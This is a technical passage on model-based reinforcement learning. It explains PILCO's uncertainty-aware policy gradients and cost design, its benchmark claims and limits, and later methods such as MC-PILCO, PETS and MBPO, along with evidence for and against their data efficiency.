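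$$\frac{d\mu_t}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \mu_t}{\partial \mu_{t-1}}\frac{d\mu_{t-1}}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial \mu_t}{\partial \Sigma_{t-1}}\frac{d\Sigma_{t-1}}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial \mu_t}{\partial \theta}$$

A similar equation holds for Σₜ. PILCO works forward from the first step, carrying these derivatives along with the predictions.

Suppose a system follows x′ = x + a, the policy is a = −θx with θ = 0.2, and the state starts at 2. The mean is 1.6 after one step and 1.28 after two. The derivative of the first mean with respect to θ is −2. This contributes 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6 to the derivative of the second mean, and the direct effect of θ on the second action contributes another −1.6. The total is −3.2, half of it from the first action, so a slightly larger θ would bring the state closer to zero.

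Nguyen and Widrow had passed errors through a neural-network model in much the same way, but along a single trajectory. PILCO's gradient also accounts for how each policy parameter affects the uncertainty of later states. PILCO can therefore improve a policy by making it steer the system through regions where the model's predictions are more reliable, even if the average trajectory hardly changes.

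An exact gradient also makes it practical to train policies with many parameters. Estimating the gradient by changing one parameter at a time would take more than 300 extra rollouts for the cart-pole policy. Random sampling gives noisy estimates, and Deisenroth and Rasmussen note that the noise grows quickly with the number of parameters. With the exact gradient, PILCO can use standard optimisers such as conjugate gradients or L-BFGS, which use information from earlier steps to choose better search directions.

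### A cost that makes uncertainty attractive

PILCO's usual cost depends only on the distance d between the current state and a target:

$$c(x) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\Big)$$

The cost is 0 at the target and levels off at 1 far away, and the width σ_c sets how quickly it rises. It includes no penalty for speed or effort. A policy that reaches the target too fast overshoots and incurs more cost at later steps, so the policy can still learn to slow down.

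In one dimension, if the predicted state has a mean distance of m from the target and a standard deviation of s, the expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}[c] = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2/\sigma_c^2}} \exp\Big(-\frac{m^2}{2(\sigma_c^2 + s^2)}\Big)$$

With a cost width of 1, this gives:

| Mean distance from the target | Expected cost, s = 0.1 | Expected cost, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.55 |

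Far from the target, the uncertain prediction has the lower expected cost. A state that is almost certainly 3 units away has a cost close to the maximum of 1. If the state might be anywhere within a few units of that point, it has some chance of being near the target, where the cost is low, and being further away can add very little to the cost. When the prediction is centred on the target, uncertainty can only raise the expected cost. A little more uncertainty lowers the expected cost when m² is greater than σ_c² + s² and raises it when m² is smaller.

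PILCO therefore explores even though its policy search greedily minimises expected cost, without random actions or an exploration bonus. Early on, most predictions end far from the target, so the search favours policies that lead to poorly known states that might be close to it. The next real trial collects data there. If the system ends up 3 units from the target, the model's uncertainty shrinks and the expected cost of going there rises from 0.82 towards 0.99, so the search moves to other policies. If the system ends up near the target, the search starts to favour policies that get there predictably.

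This exploration is narrower than that of R-MAX or Dyna-Q+, which treat every untried action as promising. PILCO favors uncertain outcomes only when they include some chance of low cost. It is not guaranteed to find a good policy. Once a policy reaches the target reliably, PILCO is unlikely to search for a quicker route through unfamiliar states.

The shape of the cost determines whether averaging over models makes a policy bold or cautious. A quadratic cost of d²/2 is almost the same as the saturating cost close to the target, but it keeps rising with distance. At a mean distance of 3, its expected value is 4.5 for a standard deviation of 0.1 and 6.5 for a standard deviation of 2. For the same mean distance, a more uncertain prediction always has a higher expected cost. Schneider's planner was also cautious, because dropping the pole had an enormous cost. When Deisenroth and colleagues added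 obstacles to PILCO's cost, the policy kept well away from them while the model was still uncertain.

The quadratic cost also focuses the policy search on the least reliable parts of a rollout. Suppose the model's prediction is very uncertain, with a mean 10 units from the target and a standard deviation of 20. The quadratic cost changes at a rate of 10 per unit of mean distance, even though the mean is almost arbitrary. The saturating cost changes at a rate of only 0.001, so this step has almost no influence on the policy.

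Uncertainty can also keep the search from stalling when the predicted state is far from the target. At a distance of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope of the expected saturating cost is only about one ten-millionth. With a standard deviation of 2, the slope is 0.015, which is large enough to guide the optimiser. A model that discards its uncertainty can therefore leave the optimiser with almost no gradient. Deisenroth and Rasmussen point out that even PILCO can get stuck if the cost is very narrow and none of the predicted distributions reaches the target.

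In Deisenroth's example of a simulated cart and pole, the model predicted after a single random trial that the cost would stay near 1 for about 0.7 seconds and then fall as the pole swung up. From about 1.5 seconds on, the expected cost settled near 0.8, because the model could no longer predict the pole's angle and averaged over all possible angles, including some near the target. In the actual trial that followed, the cost fell after about 0.8 seconds, and the transitions from the swing-up gave the model its first data on states closer to the target.

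The cost function is a form of prior knowledge. It lets PILCO, like Schaal's pendulum learner, plan towards a target it has never reached. This may partly explain why PILCO needs less data than methods that have to discover their rewards.

To encourage more exploration, Deisenroth considers adding b times the standard deviation of the cost at each step, with a negative b. This rewards uncertainty about the cost, which can be small even when the state is uncertain. With a cost width of 1 and a state spread of 2, the standard deviation of the cost is 0.30 at a distance of 3 from the target but only 0.002 at a distance of 10. The extra term therefore has almost no effect where the system is very unlikely to be near the target.

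### Model uncertainty as fresh noise

Like Schneider's planner, PILCO adds model uncertainty to the predicted variance at every step as if it were new random noise. However, a model's errors tend to persist from one step to the next.

In the example with one observation at input 0, suppose that the change depends only on the action and that the policy takes action 1 twice in a row. The model uncertainty for each step has a variance of 0.64. Both steps use the same unknown function, so their errors are identical, and the total variance should be 4 × 0.64, or about 2.5. PILCO treats the errors as independent and gets 2 × 0.64, or about 1.3.

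PILCO does not track which function produced the previous step, so it can predict the next state from only the mean and covariance of the current one, which makes the calculation manageable. Keeping the model's errors consistent from step to step would require carrying information about the function through the whole rollout, or evaluating every policy on many sampled models, as Bagnell and Schneider did.

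Treating model errors as independent from step to step can make PILCO overestimate its uncertainty as well as underestimate it. Suppose a system follows x′ = b − x, where b is an unknown constant. After two steps, the state is b − (b − x) = x, so the error in b cancels out. If b were drawn independently at each step, the variances of the two errors would add instead. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge that assuming independence can underestimate model uncertainty, but they describe moment matching as typically conservative. In their simulations, the predicted distributions were usually not overconfident.

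## What PILCO achieved and where it stops working

Deisenroth and Rasmussen tested PILCO on a real cart with a pendulum hanging from it. The policy had to push the cart back and forth to swing the pendulum up, then balance it in the middle of the track. No linear policy can do both. PILCO learned the task from 17.5 seconds of practice over a handful of trials. It learned about as quickly in a simulation with different masses and friction.

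PILCO also learned to control a simulated cart carrying two pendulums, one attached to the end of the other. Engineers usually design one controller to swing such a system up and a second to balance it. PILCO learned a single policy for both, using 60 to 90 seconds of practice.

The third task was to keep a simulated unicycle upright. One motor turned the wheel and another turned a heavy flywheel that kept the unicycle from tipping sideways. In 1,000 test runs, the learned policy kept it upright about 93% of the time. Some failures were unavoidable because the motors were too weak to recover from the most extreme starting angles.

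| Task | State variables | Policy parameters | Trials | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pendulum (real) | 4 | 305 | 10 or fewer | 17.5 s |
| Cart and double pendulum (simulated) | 6 | 1,816 | 20–30 | 60–90 s |
| Unicycle (simulated) | 12 | 28 | about 20 | 20–30 s |
| Robot arm, one block (real) | 3 | 16 | 10 | 50 s |

The unicycle had the most state variables but needed less practice than the double pendulum. Its trials were short because each ended when the unicycle fell over. The policy also only had to keep it near upright, where a linear policy is enough and the model has to be accurate in only a small part of the state space. The result therefore doesn't show that PILCO can control any system with 12 state variables. Deisenroth and Rasmussen wrote that PILCO's data efficiency in high dimensions depends on how complex the dynamics and the policy are.

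### Stacking blocks with a $370 arm

In *Learning to Control a Low-Cost Manipulator using Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Deisenroth, Rasmussen and Fox used PILCO to build a tower of foam blocks with a cheap plastic arm. The arm had no sensors in its joints, and tapping its base made the gripper swing in a radius of about 2 centimetres. A depth camera located the block in the gripper, and the state consisted only of the block's three coordinates. The policy sent commands to four motors twice a second. After five seconds, the gripper opened and dropped the block.

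PILCO trained a separate policy for each of the five blocks it had to place. Training each policy took ten trials, or 50 seconds, but all five shared the same random first trial, so training for the whole tower took 230 seconds. The researchers repeated the training four times and tested every policy with ten drops. Average success ranged from 42.5% to 100%, depending on the block. The lowest figure was due to one training run that hadn't found a good policy for that block after ten trials.

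Keeping the model from one block to the next cut the total practice to 90 seconds and raised the lowest success rate to 82.5%. Each new block then took only two more trials. Resetting the policy's parameters before each block made little difference, so the shorter practice time came from reusing the model.

In another version of the task, the arm started below the top of the tower and had to move around it. Without a penalty for touching the tower, the arm hit it in 75 of 200 training trials. With a penalty around each block, it did so in only 7. The success rate for placing blocks rose from 33–50% to 70–97%, although learning took one or two trials longer to show results. The 2015 journal article by Deisenroth and colleagues describes this work as avoiding obstacles without any collisions, even during training, but the original counts show a few.

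### Was it ten times faster than other methods?

Deisenroth and Rasmussen claimed that PILCO learned the cart-pole task with at most a tenth of the practice that any other method starting from scratch needed. They took the other methods' figures from seven papers published between 1999 and 2010. The comparison therefore didn't control for differences in the cart, the length of trials or the test of success.

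Two of the seven methods, by Martin Riedmiller and Hado van Hasselt, only balanced the pole and didn't have to swing it up. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledged this, and the chart in the 2015 article leaves both out. Including them probably didn't make PILCO look better, since balancing is the easier task.

A more serious difference is that PILCO had a formula for the cost of every state, while Doya's agent, another of the seven, had to discover its rewards. Deisenroth and Rasmussen replied to the related objection that PILCO learned quickly because its cost function was helpful. They reported that PILCO could solve the task even with a cost width of a millionth of a metre, which penalises almost every state equally. But even that cost function gives the agent the exact position of the target.

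The claim also excludes methods that learn from demonstrations. Schaal's robot arm balanced a pole on its first trial after a 30-second human demonstration, though it didn't have to swing the pole up.

Bates (2021), in *Virtual Reinforcement Learning for Balancing an Inverted Pendulum in Real Time*, compared PILCO with three model-free methods on a single simulated pendulum. Bates plotted progress over ten trials for PILCO and a thousand for the other methods, and concluded that PILCO needed at most about a tenth as many samples. This supports the claim that PILCO needs far fewer samples than model-free learning, but only for balancing. PILCO also needed far more computation and memory.

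PILCO has since lost its lead over other methods that use Gaussian processes. Amadio, Dalla Libera and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application*, ran the published PILCO code against two successors on the same simulated cart-pole. Black-DROPS searches for policy parameters without using gradients. Their own method, MC-PILCO, predicts by random sampling instead of moment matching. Each method had 50 learning runs of five 3-second trials:

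| Success after | PILCO | Black-DROPS | MC-PILCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Trial 2 | 4% | 4% | 14% |
| Trial 3 | 20% | 30% | 76% |
| Trial 4 | 36% | 68% | 98% |
| Trial 5 | 42% | 86% | 100% |

Deisenroth and colleagues had reported about 95% success for PILCO after 15 to 20 seconds of practice on a similar simulation. The newer test was harder because it added measurement noise and required the pole to stay within 10 degrees of upright for the whole last second. In the earlier test, the pole's tip only had to be close to the target for the last half second.

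### Learning without model uncertainty

Deisenroth and colleagues tested whether PILCO needs its model uncertainty by running it on the simulated cart-pole with only the GP's mean prediction. They kept moment matching and still accounted for uncertainty about the starting state. The full version succeeded 94.52% of the time, and the version without model uncertainty never succeeded.

Deisenroth and colleagues explain that random actions rarely bring the pole near upright, so the model has to extrapolate to predict a swing-up. Without the model's predictive variance, the predicted trajectories are essentially arbitrary and end far from the target, where the saturating cost gives the policy search almost no gradient.

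This failure differs from model exploitation, in which a policy scores well by taking advantage of the model's errors. Here, the search never found a policy that scored well. The experiment therefore shows that model uncertainty can keep the search moving, but not that it prevents exploitation.

The result also depends on this combination of model and cost. Atkeson's robot learned to swing up a pendulum without accounting for uncertainty in its model, although it started from a human demonstration and used a cost that kept it near the demonstrated movement. A quadratic cost would also have given PILCO's search a gradient far from the target, though perhaps a misleading one.

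McAllister and Rasmussen provide more direct evidence that averaging over models reduces exploitation. They trained several policies on the same 22 seconds of data from a simulated cart-pole with noisy sensors. One policy used a method by Patrick Dallaire and colleagues that plans with only the most probable model. That model predicted almost perfect control, but the policy performed much worse in the simulation. For the policies trained on the full distribution of models, the predicted and actual costs were similar.

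Underestimating the uncertainty hurts performance less than ignoring it. Deisenroth and colleagues compared moment matching with linearisation, which is faster but underestimates the uncertainty. On the cart-pole, the success rate was about 95% with moment matching and about 83% with linearisation. On a two-link arm with a motor at each joint, the rates were about 95% and 80%.

Each method had only eight learning runs on the cart-pole, with 20 tests after each trial. One run that never learned the task would lower its method's average by 12.5 percentage points, about the size of the gap. The similar result on the second task makes it less likely that the gap is due to chance.

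### Computation grows with the square of the data

PILCO has to consider every pair of transitions in its data to predict the variance of one step, so doubling the data makes each prediction take four times as long. Computation time also grows with the cube of the number of state variables.

This makes policy evaluation much slower when control decisions are frequent. If a policy acts a hundred times a second instead of ten, each trial produces ten times as many transitions, so each predicted step takes 100 times as much computation. A rollout of the same duration also has ten times as many steps, so evaluating a policy once takes about 1,000 times as long.

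On the block-stacking arm, PILCO took one to three minutes to train a policy after each trial, so 50 seconds of practice required roughly 10 to 30 minutes of computing. Running the finished policy takes very little computation. For larger data sets, Deisenroth and colleagues switched to a sparse GP, an approximation that summarises the data with fewer points. They did this from 400 transitions on the arm and after 300 in the experiments for the 2015 article.

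*From Pixels to Torques*, a 2015 paper on learning control from images, reports that ten trials of PILCO took about ten hours of computing time with two state variables and 1,000 data points. With 20 state variables, they took a few days.

To reduce computation, MC-PILCO learns GPs only for the velocities and calculates the positions from those velocities. For example, a cart that speeds up from 1 to 1.2 metres per second over 0.05 seconds moves about 0.055 metres. Calculating positions this way halves the number of GPs and made no significant difference to success. MC-PILCO can also discard transitions that the model already predicts with low uncertainty from the rest of the data.

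In Amadio and colleagues' tests, MC-PILCO's computing time grew in proportion to the number of state variables, whereas PILCO's grew at least as fast as the square of that number. Both grew with the square of the amount of data. A graphics processor kept MC-PILCO's time almost constant over the range they tested, because it can simulate many samples in parallel. Even so, five trials on the cart-pole took an average of 34 minutes with MC-PILCO and 28 with PILCO. The programs used different programming languages, so these times are only roughly comparable.

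### Sampling instead of a single peak

PILCO's Gaussian predictions have only one peak, so they can't represent a cart that will go either left or right. MC-PILCO instead simulates 400 trajectories, called *particles*. At every step, it calculates the policy's action for each particle, gets the mean and variance of the next state from the GP, and samples the next state from that distribution. It estimates the expected cost by averaging the particles' costs.

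Random draws would normally interrupt the calculation of a gradient. MC-PILCO avoids this with the *reparameterisation trick*, which draws a standard normal number ε first and then computes

$$x_{t+1} = \mu_{t+1} + L_{t+1}\,\varepsilon$$

Here μ is the predicted mean and L is a matrix square root of the predicted covariance. In one dimension, L is the standard deviation. With a mean of 0.6, a standard deviation of 0.8 and a draw of 0.5, the next state is 1.0. If a change in the policy raises the mean to 0.7, the same draw gives 1.1. With the draw fixed, the next state is an ordinary function of the policy's parameters, so backpropagation can calculate the gradient.

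Amadio and colleagues tested PILCO and MC-PILCO on a cart that could start almost anywhere within about two metres of the centre, so the best direction for the first push depended on the starting position. MC-PILCO learned to push in either direction and succeeded from all nine starting positions in the test. PILCO always pushed in the same direction and failed from the positions furthest from the centre. The researchers had picked a run in which PILCO found a working policy, which gave it an advantage in the comparison.

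Sampling also has disadvantages. McAllister and Rasmussen point out that moment matching gives smoother gradients and fewer local optima. Two earlier attempts to use particles with a GP model had trouble training the policy. One got stuck in local optima, and in the other, PIPPS, gradients from the reparameterisation trick could become enormous and point in random directions.

Amadio and colleagues made the trick work with a wider cost function and *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the policy during training. With a narrow cost function and no dropout, MC-PILCO succeeded in 70% of runs after five trials. Widening the cost function raised this to 82%, a difference that could be due to chance, and adding dropout raised it to 100%.

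Like PILCO, MC-PILCO treats model errors as independent from one step to the next, because each particle draws a new error every time.

### Smooth dynamics and image inputs

PILCO's kernel assumes smooth dynamics, which helps when data is scarce but doesn't let the model extrapolate a known physical pattern far beyond its data. The kernel is hard to change because moment matching needs exact formulas for the mean and variance of the predictions. MC-PILCO only has to evaluate the kernel, so it can use any kind.

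Amadio and colleagues compared three kernels on the simulated cart-pole and on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a pendulum at its end:

| Kernel | Simulated success, trial 2 | Simulated success, trial 3 | Real pendulum solved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 14% | 76% | Trial 6 |
| With polynomial terms added | 36% | 88% | Trial 4 |
| With terms from the equations of motion added | 70% | 100% | Trial 3 |

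The last kernel includes the form of the physical equations but not the values of the masses or friction. It halved the practice needed on the real pendulum, but someone had to know the equations. None of these kernels is designed for sudden changes, such as a foot hitting the floor.

Another approach is to replace the GPs with a neural network. Yarin Gal, Rowan McAllister and Carl Rasmussen did this in 2016 with Deep PILCO, which uses dropout to estimate the network's uncertainty. *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) gives one reason for the change: GPs with general-purpose kernels typically do poorly when the input has many dimensions. According to Amadio and colleagues, Deep PILCO needed more real experience than PILCO to learn the same task. They suggest this is because a neural network has so many parameters to fit.

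PILCO also struggles with images, even after another program has compressed them. In *Data-Efficient Learning of Feedback Policies from Image Pixels using Deep Dynamical Models* (2015), PILCO learned to move a pendulum to its target within two or three trials when it could observe the angle and speed. It learned nothing useful when an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, reduced each image to two numbers. The autoencoder had learned only to reconstruct the images, so it could give similar images very different numbers, and a smooth movement of the pendulum became a zigzag in the model's inputs. In *From Pixels to Torques*, PILCO also failed with 20 features from a simpler compression method.

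### Local optima and the cost function

PILCO's search can stay stuck in a local optimum even with more computing time. When Amadio and colleagues allowed its optimiser more evaluations in their cart-pole test, PILCO became slower but no more successful.

PILCO also needs a cost function written in advance, and it must be able to calculate that function's average over a Gaussian and differentiate the result. It can't learn from a reward it only observes, such as a person's judgement of each trial, unless it also learns a model of that reward. Black-DROPS can use a cost function with sudden jumps because it doesn't need a gradient.

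A cost function width that suits one method may be wrong for another. With a wider cost function, MC-PILCO learned better policies, but PILCO and Black-DROPS did worse. On the block-stacking arm, Deisenroth and colleagues avoided choosing a single width by averaging four cost functions, with widths from a quarter of a block to two blocks. The narrow ones encouraged precision near the target, and the wide ones provided a gradient further away.

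Sanket Kamthe and Marc Deisenroth used the GP model differently in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Model Predictive Control* (2017). Their agent uses the model to choose a sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again from the new state, instead of training a policy between trials. It can therefore respond to an unexpected result without having learned a rule for that situation. Designers can also set explicit limits on states and actions, but in PILCO they can only discourage a dangerous state by penalizing it. The drawback is that the agent has to plan while controlling the machine, whereas PILCO only has to evaluate its policy.

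### Noisy sensors

PILCO assumes it observes the true state. This is a problem for balancing tasks, because the policy has to react strongly to small changes in the pole's angle. In McAllister and Rasmussen's experiment, PILCO's policy changed its push by about 39 newtons per radian near the balance point, so a measurement error of 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees) changed the push by about 1.2 newtons even if the pole hadn't moved.

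A *filter* reduces this noise by combining each measurement with a prediction from the model. If the predicted state is m with variance V, and the sensor reads z with noise variance S, the filtered estimate is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{S\,m + V\,z}{S + V}$$

If the model predicts an angle of 2 degrees with a variance of 1, and the sensor reads 5 degrees with a variance of 4, the estimate is (4 × 2 + 1 × 5)/5 = 2.6 degrees. It is closer to the prediction because the prediction has the lower variance.

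Adding a filter to a finished PILCO policy helps, but PILCO has trained that policy for unfiltered readings. McAllister and Rasmussen also included the filter in the simulated rollouts. The policy search then accounted for the reduced noise and produced a policy with a stronger reaction, about 82 newtons per radian, which made it better at catching a falling pole.

The experiment compared four methods using the same data and GP model, testing each policy 100 times. The paper's own method performed best. Adding a filter only after training was better than using no filter, but clearly worse than training with one. Sharing the data isolates the effect of the filter. But all the policies came from a single data set collected by the original PILCO, so the experiment doesn't show how much practice each method would need if it gathered its own data.

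Amadio and colleagues found the same effect with a different kind of filter. Many machines measure only positions, so a program has to estimate the speeds, and smoothing those estimates delays them. When MC-PILCO included these delays in its simulations, its policy succeeded in all 400 tests on a simulated cart-pole. A policy trained without the delays did equally well in the model but failed several of the 400 tests.

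### Uses in 2025 and 2026

In 2013, Bischoff and colleagues used PILCO to learn a controller for an engine throttle valve, an early industrial application. Recent work also focuses on physical systems with few state variables, where practice data is hard to collect.

Researchers still use MC-PILCO on pendulums that are hard to control. *Learning control of underactuated double pendulum with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to a double pendulum with fewer motors than joints. *Learning global control of underactuated systems with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this to a global policy, meant to work from a wide range of starting states. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Non-Linear Trajectory Optimization* (2025) adds trajectory optimisation to MC-PILCO to speed up learning.

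Robot arms are another application. In simulation, Amadio and colleagues used MC-PILCO to make a six-jointed industrial arm trace a circle. After two trials, or eight seconds of practice, the average error was 0.65 millimetres. Starting with data from a poorly tuned controller instead of random movement made the task easier. The arm had 12 state variables, as many as PILCO's unicycle ten years earlier. In *Towards Robot Skill Learning and Adaptation with Gaussian Processes* (2026), two GP-based methods for adapting demonstrated movements succeeded in every hardware test on four tasks.

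Researchers also use GPs in control tasks that require an estimate of how uncertain the predictions are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses PILCO's formulas for the mean and covariance in a *shield*, which can override a policy's actions to keep a system safe. *Tractable Stochastic Hybrid Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Processes for Repetitive Tasks* (2025) applies GP-based planning to hybrid systems, whose dynamics can switch abruptly.

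Theorists have also studied *posterior sampling*, in which an agent draws one plausible model and plans as if it were true. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves sublinear bounds on the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. The agent's average loss therefore shrinks towards zero as it gains experience, a guarantee that PILCO lacks.

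## The same loop with neural-network models

PILCO's Gaussian processes slow down as data accumulates, and their kernels assume smooth dynamics. A neural network's prediction time doesn't grow with the amount of training data, and the network can represent abrupt changes such as a foot hitting the floor. But networks tend to overfit small data sets, and an ordinary network doesn't indicate how reliable its predictions are. Researchers who replaced tables and Gaussian processes with networks therefore needed another way to estimate model uncertainty. They kept much of the rest of the earlier methods, including Dyna's short simulated steps from states the agent has visited and PILCO's practice of predicting the change in the state.

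### An ensemble in place of the Gaussian process

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced PETS, short for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling". Its model consists of five neural networks, each of which predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for every state variable. For one variable with an observed value of y, training lowers the average of

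$$\frac{(\mu - y)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2$$

The first term penalises errors, but less heavily where the predicted variance is large. The second term keeps the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. If the squared error on some kind of transition averages 4, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance is also 4.

This variance covers randomness in the system, not model uncertainty. Training doesn't constrain it far from the data, and Chua and colleagues saw it drop to zero or become extremely large in unfamiliar states. They had to keep it between the lowest and highest values found on the training data. A GP doesn't need these bounds because its variance returns to a fixed level far from the data.

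PETS estimates model uncertainty from disagreement between the networks. Each network trains on its own data set, made by drawing N transitions at random, with replacement, from the N recorded ones. On average, each set omits about 37% of the recorded transitions and repeats some of the others. If a familiar push is tested, all five networks might predict that a cart will move about 2 centimetres. For a push ten times as strong, they might predict 12, 18, 21, 25 and 34 centimetres, a spread which indicates that the data isn't enough to determine the answer. This spread is a less dependable measure of uncertainty than a GP's variance, since all five networks can also make the same wrong prediction.

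Like Kamthe and Deisenroth's GP-based agent, PETS plans again before every action instead of training a policy. PETS does this by simulating many possible action sequences. Like PILCO, it calculates the reward of a predicted state from a known formula.

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator used for robot-control benchmarks. On the half-cheetah, which has 17 state variables and 6 motors, PETS needed an eighth as much data as soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method that trains a policy and Q-values on replayed transitions. It needed 1/125 as much as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another model-free method. On all four tasks it matched PPO's final performance in fewer than 100 trials, which for the half-cheetah is at most about 17 minutes of simulated time. A GP-based planner did slightly better on the cart-pole but was too slow to run on the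 other three tasks. The learning curves plot the highest reward so far in each run, so they would not show a later fall in performance.

Saving data this way required heavy computation each time the agent chose an action. When Chua and colleagues compared search methods, they allowed 2,500 action sequences per decision. PETS tries each sequence on 20 simulated copies of the system, which makes 50,000 rollouts per decision. A robot that acts 20 times a second would have 50 milliseconds to finish them.

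Ensembles of probabilistic networks performed best on every task except the cart-pole, and a single network that did not predict a variance performed worst. Later evidence on whether predicting a variance helps is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Lutter and colleagues in which deterministic models performed about as well as probabilistic ones.

### One network per rollout, or one per step

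When PETS plans with five networks, it can predict a whole rollout with the same network or draw a new one at every step.

Suppose one network predicts that each push moves a cart 0.9 centimetres and another predicts 1.1, and neither predicts any noise. If each rollout uses the same network throughout, then after 100 pushes half the simulated carts are at 90 centimetres and half at 110. If each rollout picks a network at random for every push, the differences mostly cancel, and nearly all the carts end up within 2 centimetres of 100.

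Drawing a new network at every step treats model error as new noise each time, as PILCO does. Keeping one network for a whole rollout makes the error persist, as Bagnell and Schneider's complete models did. It also separates randomness in the system, which appears as spread among rollouts of the same network, from model uncertainty, which appears as differences between the networks' average rollouts.

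The choice of simulation method mattered little in practice. Chua and colleagues found that the type of model affected performance much more. Constant replanning may help explain this, since PETS never has to rely on the later steps of a rollout.

They also tried to train a policy by passing gradients through the ensemble, as PILCO does with its GPs, but their first attempts didn't work. They suspected the chaotic gradients that had caused problems in PIPPS. The next method avoided those gradients by using its model as Dyna does, to generate extra transitions for a model-free learner.

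### MBPO is Dyna with short rollouts

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, presented model-based policy optimisation, or MBPO:

1. Train seven networks on all the real transitions so far to predict the next state and the reward.
2. Take one real step with the current policy and store it.
3. Draw 400 states from the stored real transitions. From each one, simulate *k* steps with the current policy, choosing a network at random for every step, and store the results.
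4. Update the policy and the Q-values 20 to 40 times with SAC, using the simulated transitions.
5. Repeat from step 2, retraining the networks at regular intervals.

When *k* is 1, this method is close to the original Dyna, as Janner and colleagues point out. The main changes are the neural networks, the longer rollouts and the simulated actions chosen by the current policy.

Because MBPO starts its rollouts from stored states, they don't have to be as long as the task. The benchmark tasks last 1,000 steps, far longer than a learned model can predict. Some earlier neural-network methods simulated from the start of the task and had to shorten the task. MBPO can train on the 900th step of a trial with a one-step rollout, because it has stored a real state from that point.

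*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Koopman eNMPC* (2025) explains the random choice of network as a guard against model exploitation, since the policy can't adapt to any one network's errors.

### The best length for a rollout

Longer rollouts show the agent more of what its current policy would do, but they add more model error. Janner and colleagues derived a bound that contains both effects. It simplifies to

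$$\eta \;\ge\; \eta_{\text{branch}} - \frac{2 r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi + k\,\epsilon_m\right]$$

Here η is the policy's return in the world, η_branch is its return under branched rollouts, and r_max is the largest reward. The number ε_π measures how far the current policy's action probabilities differ from those of the policy that collected the data, and ε_m is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step, averaged over the states the current policy reaches. The first term in the brackets shrinks as *k* grows, because the rollout depends less on where the old policy went. The second term grows with every simulated step.

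Lengthening a rollout from *k* to *k* + 1 steps lowers the first term by γᵏε_π and raises the second by ε_m, so the extra step helps as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ at 0.99 and ε_π at 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m is 0.05 and 11 steps if it is 0.09. If ε_m is 0.1 or more, the agent should not use the model.

An agent can't measure ε_m directly, because its data comes from the old policy. Janner and colleagues also derived a version of the bound that uses only the model's error on the old policy's data and adds 2ε_π to allow for the change of policy. In this version, an extra step adds at least twice as much error as it can remove, so the best length is always zero, which taken literally means never using the model.

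To justify using a model, they measured how quickly its error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error grew more slowly for models trained on more data, so the allowance of 2ε_π was too pessimistic.

Even the more favourable bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful in practice. In the example with a best length of 69 steps and rewards of at most 1, no policy can earn more than 100, yet the bound allows a gap of about 1,690. The bound explains why a good length might exist but does not give its value, and Janner and colleagues set the lengths separately for different tasks.

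### Ten times fewer real steps

On the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. This tenfold reduction is close to the ninefold reduction that Dyna achieved over Q-learning in the maze of Kaelbling and colleagues. MBPO learned to control a one-legged hopper in the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time and a two-legged walker in 40 minutes. Unlike PETS, it also had to learn the reward function.

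Janner and colleagues then varied the length of the rollouts on the hopper. The best schedule started with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps as the model improved. Using one-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, although the model was still fairly accurate over that length. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

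They also tested whether the gain came only from making more updates, which had explained most of one-step Dyna's advantage on Atari games. SAC with no model but a similar number of updates per real step learned only slightly faster than SAC with its usual number. On the hopper, at least, training on simulated transitions therefore helped more than extra updates on replayed ones.

The policy also did not seem to exploit the model. On the hopper, returns in the model and in the real environment rose and fell together, and on the other tasks the model tended to *underestimate* returns. A policy has few chances to exploit model errors when rollouts restart from a real state every few steps.

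### The opposite result on a second benchmark

The tests that made MBPO popular all came from one collection of tasks, OpenAI Gym. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) compared MBPO with SAC, which is MBPO without the simulated steps, on six Gym tasks and 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite, with the same settings and six runs per task. Both collections use MuJoCo and include hoppers, walkers and humanoids.

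The original MBPO code took about 0.6 seconds of computing per real step, so 300,000 steps on the Ant would take about 50 hours. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil wrote a version that ran about 40 times faster and used only one-step rollouts. On Gym, it learned from as little data as the original, so the shorter rollouts don't explain the later results.

On Gym, MBPO matched or beat SAC on every task. On the Control Suite, it never improved on a random policy in six tasks, all of which SAC could learn. On the rest, it was slower than SAC or about equal to it. The paper concludes that simulated steps hurt on all 15 tasks, although it describes MBPO as about equal to SAC on some of them.

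The problem also appeared in a second method, Aligned Latent Models (ALM), so it wasn't specific to SAC. ALM simulates steps in a compressed state and uses a different learning rule and exploration method. It also learned nothing on the same six tasks, while a version that trained its policy only on real transitions performed well.

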